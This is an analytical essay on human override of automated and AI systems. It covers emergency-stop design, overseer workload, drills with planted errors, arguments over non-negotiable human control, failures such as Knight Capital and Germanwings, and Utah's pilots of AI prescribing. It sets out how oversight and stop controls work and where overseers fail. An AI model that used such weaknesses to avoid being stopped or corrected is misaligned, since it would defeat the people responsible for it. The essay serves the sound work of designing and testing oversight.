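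Shneiderman (2016), in *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, recommends making actions reversible wherever possible, because people worry less when they know they can undo a mistake. The unit of reversal, he adds, may be one action, a data-entry task or a whole group of actions. This choice can decide whether an override is usable. A caseworker who can undo only a whole day's decisions will hesitate to do so for one family. But if software has made 600 wrong decisions and she has to undo them one at a time, she may not finish before the payment run, so she needs to be able to undo decisions both individually and in bulk. The interface also has to state accurately what "undo" covers, since a button that corrects the record but not the payment gives false reassurance.

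### Authority without fear

TechDispatch observes that other overseers, like the Polish advisers, may hesitate to override a system for fear that it will later prove right. The briefing also describes how the English exams regulator Ofqual set grades in 2020 with an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower results than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

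Loyalty to an employer also affects how people use an override. TechDispatch describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Telling such staff that they may override the system would probably change little unless the company also changed what it rewards.

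Herrmann assigns much of this work to managers. They should set out who may intervene and under what conditions, encourage staff to intervene, and tell anyone else the intervention affects. If a resident overrides a smart home's alarm, for example, the security service must be able to confirm that the resident did it.

ISO 13850 requires emergency stops to be designed so that a person can decide to press one without having to consider the effects. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller, for example, shouldn't have to weigh the cost of lost production. An employer can support this rule by promising not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith, even if it proves unnecessary.

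### From pausing to changing a threshold

The time needed for an override depends on what the person has to work out. Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by how much planning they require.

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects an output | Halting automatic parking while children pass |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes the decision in this case | Steering by hand through a construction site |
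| 3 | Changes data, a rule or a threshold for this case | Tolerating larger pressure swings before replacing a pump |
| 4 | Makes such a change to learn from the result | Checking whether past correct warnings would still have appeared |
| 5 | Changes a rule for a future period or type of case | Reducing garden watering for several days |
| 6 | Intervenes in several connected processes | Delaying several household appliances until the sun returns |

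Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of action and has not tested them in experiments. The order is plausible for the lower levels, though taking over can be much harder than the table implies for someone who has not been following events. Designers can still infer from the order that the pause should be the quickest control to reach, followed by manual takeover, and that threshold changes should wait until nobody is in immediate danger.

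Changing a threshold also carries a risk that a pause does not. If a caseworker relaxes an income check for one family and doesn't restore it, the looser check will apply to every later claim. Herrmann therefore limits an intervention to one case or a set period, so that the system works as the next user expects. When staff keep making the same correction, such as fixing the same name-matching fault every week, he recommends changing the system permanently.

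### A stop that works when the machine does not

ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode. The stop must not interfere with other protections, such as a mechanism that frees a trapped person. The parts that carry out the stop must also meet one of two minimum reliability levels. One of these, Performance Level c, corresponds to fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours.

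ISO describes two ways of stopping a machine. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately, while a category 1 stop uses power to bring them to rest under control and then cuts it. The designer chooses between them by assessing the risk, because a heavy spinning part may be safer if a motor slows it. For an AI agent, either kind of stop has to run outside the agent. The equivalent of category 0 is to cancel the agent's access at once, and the equivalent of category 1 is to let it complete or undo the transaction in progress first, so that one account isn't debited without the other being credited.

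The rules for portable controls also work well for software. A wireless control panel may be out of range or switched off, so at least one stop must always be available on the machine. Designers must also keep people from confusing active and inactive stops, for example by lighting only the active one or covering the inactive one. A stop button in a phone app should turn grey when the app loses its connection, and the user should know where to find another.

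The standard has limits that make it a poor model for some AI systems. It excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it does not cover reversal. It also forbids using the stop as a substitute for other safeguards. An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state. Its designers can let a pilot disconnect a faulty function without first weighing the consequences only if the aircraft is controllable without that function.

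### Easy to press, deliberate to release

The easier a control is to reach, the more often people will operate it by accident. A cover can help prevent this, but it also delays deliberate use. If the cover takes one second to lift, a robot arm moving at half a metre a second travels another half metre before anyone can press the button. Too many accidental stops are also dangerous, because staff may start looking for ways to disable the button.

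Under ISO 13850, designers should first try to prevent accidental presses of an emergency stop button by placing it away from heavy traffic or choosing a suitable size and shape. They may add a raised guard around the button (a shroud) only when it is necessary and other measures are impracticable. According to IDEC, the standard did not permit such guards until the 2015 revision. The guard must not make the button harder to operate.

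The standard makes the stop harder to release than to press. The previous edition (ISO, 2006) already required the button to latch mechanically and a person to reset it by hand. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, which needs a separate command, and the instructions must tell staff to find out why someone pressed the button before they release it. IDEC, which sells lockable switches, suggests that each person entering a danger zone put their own padlock on the pressed button, so that nobody can restart the machine while a colleague is still inside. An AI agent that several people have halted could work the same way, getting no new access until each of them agrees.

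This conflicts with Herrmann's proposal that a pause should end by itself. The safer rule depends on whether the system is more dangerous on or off. A press should stay off because someone's hand may be in it, but a brake assistant or a suspended insulin pump should come back on because the user is in more danger without it.

In software, confirmation serves the same purpose as the guard. Shneiderman recommends requiring few confirmations, such as one before deletion, and giving modest feedback after frequent, minor actions and more substantial feedback after rare, major ones. Applied to overrides, this means asking for confirmation in proportion to the harm a mistaken click could do, and placing it before the more dangerous choice. A caseworker should be able to hold a refusal with one click but have to confirm its release. Poland's job centres did the opposite by requiring an explanation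 only for changing a profile.

Confirmation cannot help where neither choice is safer, as when a missile-defence crew has to launch or veto.

### What overseers need from their work

A control can meet every technical requirement and still go unused because the overseer is bored or unsure what her job is. To learn what overseers need, Faas and colleagues held four design workshops with six computer science students and six psychology researchers, all with grading experience. Each group of three checked the marks an AI model had given to 82 exam answers. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer, and then discussed the work and designed a better interface on paper.

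Most participants began by grading every answer again themselves. They later judged this inefficient, and many felt frustrated or useless. Some found it more worthwhile to look for students whom the AI had wrongly failed. Faas and colleagues identified four needs:

- a clear understanding of the overseer's role and responsibilities
- insight into what the AI can do and how it reaches its decisions
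- a meaningful contribution to the result
- contact with other overseers and with the AI

To meet these needs, two groups left the "accept" button for individual answers out of their designs because it drew them back into grading everything. One separated finding errors from fixing them. Participants also wanted to sort answers by the AI's confidence and start with the lowest. That would save time, but an AI can be wrong even when its confidence is high, so overseers should also check a random sample of high-confidence answers. Some participants wanted a chatty, human-like AI to keep them company, which the researchers warn could increase bias.

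Faas and colleagues combined the results with a theory of job design to produce 12 points, from varied tasks to manageable workloads. They offer these as things for designers to consider, because improving one may worsen another. For example, showing an overseer how many answers she hasn't checked gives her feedback but may push her back to checking all of them. The workshops involved 12 people aged 20 to 32 and studied their experience, not how many errors they caught. Removing the "accept" button would be wrong wherever a person has to approve each decision, because that person would then be supervising decisions instead of approving them.

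### Planted errors, drills and restoration

Planting errors is the direct way to test whether people notice them. AESIA confines its forced-error mode to testing and training, but TechDispatch describes a method for live work. In Threat Image Projection, software adds realistic but fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments during security screening, then immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. This is safe because missing a fictional threat harms no one. A benefits agency could similarly add invented claimants to its caseworkers' queue and block any real payments or letters, but a hospital could not safely plant a wrong dose for a real patient.

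A small test can overstate how well an overseer catches errors. Someone who catches only 86% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 errors planted in a test (0.86^20). The test also needs unusual cases in which the system is right, since an overseer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

A timed drill tests the remaining steps. The clock should start at the first sign of trouble, not when an instructor announces the exercise, and the overseer should face the alarms and interruptions of a real failure. An average time can hide failures. Suppose harm becomes unavoidable after 60 seconds. Twenty drills could average 42 seconds even if four of them took more than 60, which would mean the control failed one time in five. Some drills should also disable the usual screen or network connection to check whether the control depends on the system it is meant to stop.

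A restoration test checks whether people can return to the earlier state. For data, staff restore a copy on a separate system, time the restoration and check how recent the newest record is. If the last copy dates from 2 a.m. and the failure happens at 5 p.m., they will lose 15 hours of work however fast they restore the copy. For a decision, testers can take one corrected refusal and check whether the correction reached the payment, the debt record and any other office that received the original result. They should also switch the system off for a morning and see whether the service continues.

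Finally, a log should record what the overseer saw, because the system's output and the person's final decision don't show whether the crucial warning was on the screen. An investigator also needs the evidence and alarms displayed, the software version, how long the case was open, and any override attempts the system refused. Such a record can protect the overseer. TechDispatch warns organisations against blaming the person at the controls, and suggests asking why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage.

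Herrmann also proposes that employees note why they intervened, which helps developers find recurring faults. But requiring notes can discourage overrides, as the Polish case suggests. An organisation could avoid this by asking for brief reasons afterwards, both for overrides and for a sample of accepted outputs.

### Checklists or experiments

Regulators and companies will be tempted to replace these tests with a much cheaper checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares the two approaches. An auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training, but neither fact shows that anyone will stop the system in time. Experiments can show that, but they require expertise in psychology or interface research and may take several studies to produce a reliable answer. Results from one workplace may not apply to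 another, and it is unclear how often a company should repeat a test after it updates the software or changes its staff.

Some requirements are hard to test by either method. Fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so testers have no single correct answer to compare with the overseer's. The paper warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible. Small firms without compliance departments would suffer most from the uncertainty.

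The paper suggests combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This approach is sensible for minor systems but too weak for dangerous ones, because a clear result can also be wrong. It would be better to decide whether to run an experiment based on how severe the possible harm is. Designers have less reason to object than it may seem, since Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* already tells them not to use its 18 guidelines as a simple checklist.

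Not every deployer needs a research team to test its override. In a few days, a benefits office could plant 20 invented claims, run an unannounced drill and trace one reversed decision through to payment. The results would be too rough to compare two interface designs, but they would reveal if nobody uses the override or if a reversed decision never leads to payment.

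## Why some domains allow no exception

Some researchers and campaigners hold that in certain domains an organisation may never run a system without an override, and they call human control "non-negotiable". Tests and drills can show whether an override works, but not whether one is required. "Non-negotiable" has at least three meanings, and the arguments for human control don't support all of them equally.

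| Meaning | What it rules out | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unwaivable | Giving the control up by contract or consent | A pump maker's terms say that the patient surrenders the right to stop a dose |
| Untradeable | Removing the control to gain accuracy or speed | A court forbids judges to depart from a risk score because the score predicts better |
| Indispensable | Using any system that lacks the control | A clinic relies on software whose results nobody can review |

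A law can adopt one meaning without the others. Under the GDPR, for example, a person who consents to an automated decision keeps the right to human intervention, but a legislature may authorise such decisions with other safeguards.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) states the third meaning plainly. The paper discusses autonomous diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, which analyse a patient's data and produce a result for someone to act on, with no mandatory clinician review. It calls human override a "non-negotiable structural requirement" of deployment and says buyers should verify it before signing a contract. A system fails if neither patient nor clinician can have its output reviewed before it takes effect, "regardless of the system's technical performance". That last phrase adds the second meaning to the third. The paper does not address whether a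 patient could sign away this right.

One of their cases is software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania. It is useful mainly because it works where there are no radiologists. Patients have no formal way to ask for a clinician to check the result, and someone who gets a false negative can go home untreated and infectious. In an early validation study, the software scored 0.84 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means it separates the sick from the healthy perfectly, so one would expect it to make mistakes.

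In this case, a strict rule could also leave more tuberculosis undetected. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people screened have tuberculosis and the software finds 16 of them. If the rule stops the screening because no radiologist is available, the clinic may find none. Brown and Yamoah do not fully settle whether their rule would stop it. They introduce the rule as a response to the lack of mandatory review, but the override they then describe operates on request. A clinic could provide an override on request by sending disputed images to a radiologist elsewhere. That would not help a patient who has no reason to doubt a false negative, so someone would also have to check a sample of the negative results.

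They describe their principles as hypotheses and leave to future research whether overrides are feasible in poorly resourced clinics. This is candid, but it fits poorly with the term "non-negotiable".

### Errors nobody has found and harm nobody can undo

The most practical argument for keeping an override has four premises:

1. Tests will miss some of a system's errors.
2. Some of those errors will cause harm that nobody can undo.
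3. A person who can override the system will prevent some of that harm.
4. The override costs less than the harm it prevents.

Part of the override's value is what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. In a 1974 paper on preserving natural environments, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that someone who expects to learn more should count the loss of choice against any irreversible step.

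Suppose a hospital could save £20 million by automating dosing and dismissing the staff who know how to dose by hand, but there is a 10% chance that the software has a hidden fault that would cost £150 million. The hospital could instead keep the staff for another year, which would reduce the saving by £4 million. Assume that if the fault exists, the staff find it that year before it does harm, and the hospital keeps manual dosing and saves nothing.

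automate now = 20 − 0.1 × 150 = £5 million

wait a year = 0.9 × (20 − 4) = £14.4 million

Automating now looks worthwhile on its own, yet waiting is worth £9.4 million more.

A calculation of this kind cannot justify a rule without exceptions, because different costs can reverse its result. If waiting cost £15 million, its value would fall to £4.5 million and the hospital should automate at once. Staff can also cause irreversible harm themselves by overriding a correct dose.

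Defenders can reply that the 10% figure is a guess for a new system, and that the company best placed to estimate it profits from a low estimate. A fixed rule means the hospital doesn't have to trust that estimate. This reply is good while evidence is thin, but it weakens with every year of well-monitored use. It justifies a strong presumption in favour of the override, but one that evidence can rebut.

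### Someone to answer for the decision

The argument from accountability runs as follows:

1. When a decision seriously harms someone, a person must answer for it.
2. Nobody can fairly answer for a decision she could not control.
3. A machine cannot answer for anything.
4. Therefore a person must control the decision.

Brown and Yamoah rely on a version of this when they argue that a clinician who endorses a system's output remains accountable for it, but that without review it is unclear who is accountable.

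But the conclusion does not follow from the premises. A carmaker is liable for faulty brakes even if no executive inspected the car. The law could likewise hold a deployer liable for every output of its system, whether or not anyone reviewed it.

Adding an overseer can move blame away from the people who had the most control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an overseer a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a passage that TechDispatch quotes, she writes that the moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

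In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, so this is not a pure example of Elish's idea, but Uber had made one person's attention the last protection in a job where hours could pass without any need to intervene.

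Defenders of human control can reply to Elish with their second premise, which also protects the overseer. An overseer who lacked time or information did not control the decision, and the people who designed her job should answer for it. This reply seems right, and it means the argument always requires a named person or organisation to be liable, but only sometimes requires an individual who can override the system.

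### The dignity of the person judged

A different argument starts from the affected person:

1. A person facing a serious judgement is entitled to give her side and have it count.
2. Only a human can understand what she says and change the decision because of it.
3. Therefore a human with power to change the decision must be available to her.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a general right to a human decision can't be justified on grounds of accuracy, participation and reason-giving, individual treatment, or effects on other people. Human officials also judge people by generalising from others, and their reasoning can be as opaque as a machine's. Where machine decisions are technically suitable, Huq would usually prefer people to have a legally enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A risk score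 is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 people given a 30% risk go on to do what it predicts.

Calibration, however, describes groups, so even a perfectly calibrated system could have harmed the parent whom software matched to another woman's tax record. She needs someone who will consider a fact missing from the data.

Huq's side can also answer that a language model could now read her letter and look for the right record. If it did so reliably, the second premise would be false as a claim about ability. Defenders would then have to say that she is owed a hearing from another person even if a machine would reach the same result. Many people feel this way about a prison sentence or the removal of a child, but fewer do about a parking fine.

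So the argument covers only some decisions, and for those it supports a right to be heard, which the affected person can choose to use. It doesn't give an overseer any power over the other cases. It also doesn't apply to an insulin pump, because a pump doesn't make judgments about people.

### Control of one's own body and affairs

The pump falls under an argument from self-determination:

1. A competent adult may decide what happens to her body and, within the law, to her affairs, even if she decides unwisely.
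2. A system that doses her, spends her money or deletes her mail acts on her body or affairs.
3. Permission to do so lasts only while she maintains it.
4. Therefore she must be able to stop the system.

Brown and Yamoah similarly treat the patient's right to refuse an AI's involvement, or to seek human review, as an extension of ordinary medical consent. The third premise best supports reading this right as one the patient cannot waive, because a consent form she signed last year cannot establish what she wants today.

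Critics can argue that if the choice to override a system belongs to the user, she should be free to give it up. People sometimes have good reasons to bind themselves. Some gamblers ask casinos to bar them, and an insulin pump user who has given herself a dose while half asleep may want manual dosing locked overnight.

The reply depends on who wants the restriction and how long it lasts. The overnight lock serves her own purpose and ends in the morning, whereas a permanent waiver in a manufacturer's terms serves the manufacturer, and she may have to accept it to get treatment. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it.

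This argument supports something weaker than an override. A patient may refuse a drug, but she cannot make a doctor prescribe the one she prefers. The argument also doesn't cover systems that act mainly on other people.

### When the person in control is the danger

In the study of American bail judges, about nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If the override can't be traded for accuracy, the court must let all of them keep it and accept more missed court dates and new arrests. Defenders of this rule usually propose to improve the override instead, for example by requiring a second judge to agree. But this limits the first judge's power for the sake of accuracy, which is the trade the rule was supposed to forbid.

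Someone who means to do harm can also use an override. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The aircraft descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that the co-pilot had acted deliberately.

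The captain could normally have opened the door with an emergency code, but a switch in the cockpit let the person inside refuse entry. Aircraft makers had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out. The lock and the autopilot both carried out the commands of the person at the controls, and nobody else could overrule him.

An automatic recovery system like the one on the F-16 might have pulled the aircraft up, but an F-16 pilot can override it. A version that no pilot could override would recreate the danger of the 737 MAX whenever it acted on a false reading. Giving either the pilot or the machine unconditional final authority is therefore unsafe. Sharing authority between people keeps humans in control without trusting any one of them completely. After the Germanwings crash, the European aviation regulator recommended that airlines keep two authorised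 people in the cockpit at all times. In 2016 it let each airline decide whether to do so based on its own risk assessment.

### When there is no time, or undoing hurts others

An airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second, before a driver can react. If every high-stakes system needed a human override at the moment of action, carmakers could not install airbags. People who consider human override indispensable therefore have to count earlier control as override, such as switching off the passenger airbag before fitting a child seat.

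This makes the rule sensible, but almost any system could then satisfy it, because its owner could have left it switched off. As with autonomous weapons, earlier control should count only if the person can predict what the system will do. An airbag easily qualifies because it does one thing in one situation, while a trading agent that devises its own strategies does not.

Finance also shows why nobody can have an unconditional right to reversal. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital was running new trading software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a reused setting activated old code that kept sending orders after the market had filled them. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, the software made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing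 the new code from the other seven servers, which made them run the old code too. Knight lost over $460 million.

The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where the price had moved by at least 30%, and let all the other trades stand. Suppose a pension fund had sold shares to Knight at $10.50, after Knight's own buying pushed the price up from $10, and had spent the money on other shares. Cancelling the sale would give the fund back shares now worth $10 and leave it without the cash for its purchase. The fund had done nothing wrong and could not have known that the buyer was a faulty program. But when a price moves by 30%, a professional trader should suspect a mistake. Where other people have relied on an action in good faith, the party that made the error should usually bear the loss or pay compensation.

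### Oversight that makes a bad system acceptable

Drawing on a survey of 41 oversight policies, Green argues that people may be unable to oversee algorithms and that requiring them to do so can make dangerous algorithms politically acceptable. For example, a legislature that considers an algorithm too dangerous for criminal sentencing may permit it on condition that a person oversees it. If people cannot do that job, the danger remains. A "non-negotiable" override could make such an algorithm even more acceptable than a modest override would, because it sounds like the strictest safeguard available.

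Defenders of requiring an override can reply that an override is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be acceptable. This is logically correct, but officials tend to treat an override as sufficient, as Poland's labour ministry did with its job-centre profiles.

Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate at all and that evidence supports its planned oversight. The agency would then need public approval. Defenders of strict human control have good reason to accept this proposal, because an agency without that evidence could not adopt the algorithm.

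### Why financial regulators doubt the human in the loop

Some financial regulators now doubt that people can check everything AI agents do. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in the speech *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". A month earlier, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important to retain overall accountability.

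Regulated firms take a similar view. At three roundtables in late 2025, participants said that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes (Bank of England, 2026). In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from banks, technology companies and universities discussed whether agents might act too fast for kill switches. Some worried that using a kill switch to shut down a faulty system could also impede payments across the financial system.

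All of this is compatible with keeping human control. Breeden's remark was about all agent actions, and in the same speech she also raised the possibility of guardrails that would halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. FSB (2026) has proposed 12 sound practices for financial institutions that use AI, and Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists human oversight among the subjects they cover.

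In Britain, the Mills Review for the Financial Conduct Authority sets out five roles for people working with AI. These range from an operator whom AI assists on request, through an approver who signs off on key steps, to an observer who monitors AI as it carries out approved actions, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) adds that the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm, will not change. As firms move towards the observer role, an executive therefore remains answerable for a system even though nobody approves its individual actions.

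Holding executives liable works better for financial losses than for physical harm. A bank can refund a wrong payment with interest, but punishing an executive does not bring back a patient. Liability prevents harm only if it makes executives build better controls beforehand. Knight's managers had a strong financial reason to avoid a $460 million loss, yet they had no quick way to stop it. The regulators' doubts are a good reason not to require approval of every action, but they do not justify running a system without a working way to stop it.

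### How Utah loosens a physician's control

Utah has allowed exceptions through a regulatory sandbox since 2024. The state relaxes a rule for one company for a limited time to learn whether the rule should change. The sandbox's first clinical pilot let software from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covered 192 drugs.

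In October 2026 Utah went further by allowing an AI from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne to adults, choosing only from approved creams and other topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages, which resemble those for refills by another company, Legion Health.

| Physician's role | Nolla Health: new acne prescriptions | Legion Health: refills |
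|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription first | 100 patients | 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
| Reviews prescriptions afterwards | 500 patients, reviewed daily | 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| Checks a sample | Weekly | Monthly |

Physicians have objected to this approach. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late, and News From The States quotes its warning that proceeding without consulting it could put citizens at risk. The state refused, and officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This was true, but the pilot was designed to phase out that review.

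Opinion outside the state is also divided. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls the approach flawed and urges wariness, while Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, sees meaningful safeguards in it, according to Stanford Health Policy.

The state has since tightened one of these requirements. Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, so 240 renewals of blood-pressure tablets and ten of antidepressants might have advanced both groups of medications. Each group now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

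The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion to meet agreement rates that allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Like a low override rate, high agreement does not prove the software is right. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. But an error that affects one patient in 2,000 has about a 78% chance of not appearing among the 500 patients in Nolla's second stage. Missing such an error is probably tolerable for an acne cream, since most reactions fade once the patient stops using it, but it would not be for a blood thinner.

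Utah has loosened the requirement for physician approval but kept other controls throughout. A patient can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and a pharmacist can refer a refill to a physician. Companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and the state says it writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases to people.

The weakest part of the arrangement is that every prescription goes out under a human prescriber's licence, including those no physician saw beforehand. If one causes serious harm, that prescriber could become the crumple zone Elish describes, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. The companies must carry insurance or insure themselves, so an injured patient should at least be compensated.

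Federal law may set a further limit. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Utah's AI office says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

The office says it is less willing to test a use when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. Every prescribing pilot so far has excluded controlled substances. But the office also says that "Nothing is excluded forever", so it treats a physician's approval as something that enough evidence can replace.

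### Which meaning survives

In some domains, people should give up the power to override a system because doing so prevents harm. Airbags save lives because no human decides when they inflate, and a court that ignored how badly most judges use their overrides would be choosing avoidable harm. But the right to refuse treatment should not be traded away. A competent adult may refuse treatment however good the doctor's judgement is, and she should keep that right even if software makes better decisions.

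Every high-stakes system should have an effective human control, but for some systems that will be a stop or a limit set in advance rather than an override of each output. The qualified wording of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also permits this. Where harm is irreversible, evidence is thin and a person has time to act, a person should approve individual outputs or be able to override them, unless the deployer proves that something less is enough. Under this rule, the Tanzanian clinic could keep screening if patients could have an X-ray read again and someone checked a sample of the negative results.

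A right that cannot be waived works best in the hard cases, provided it belongs to the affected person and lets her get a human review and stop what a system is doing to her own body or affairs. Such a right would not have given the Germanwings co-pilot sole control of an aircraft, and it would not let anyone cancel other people's trades. However, a patient who insists on a human will sometimes get a worse answer than the software's. A ban on waivers would also have to cover fees and delays, because a company that charges £200 for a human review, or takes six weeks to arrange one, can deter people from using the right without asking them to sign it away.
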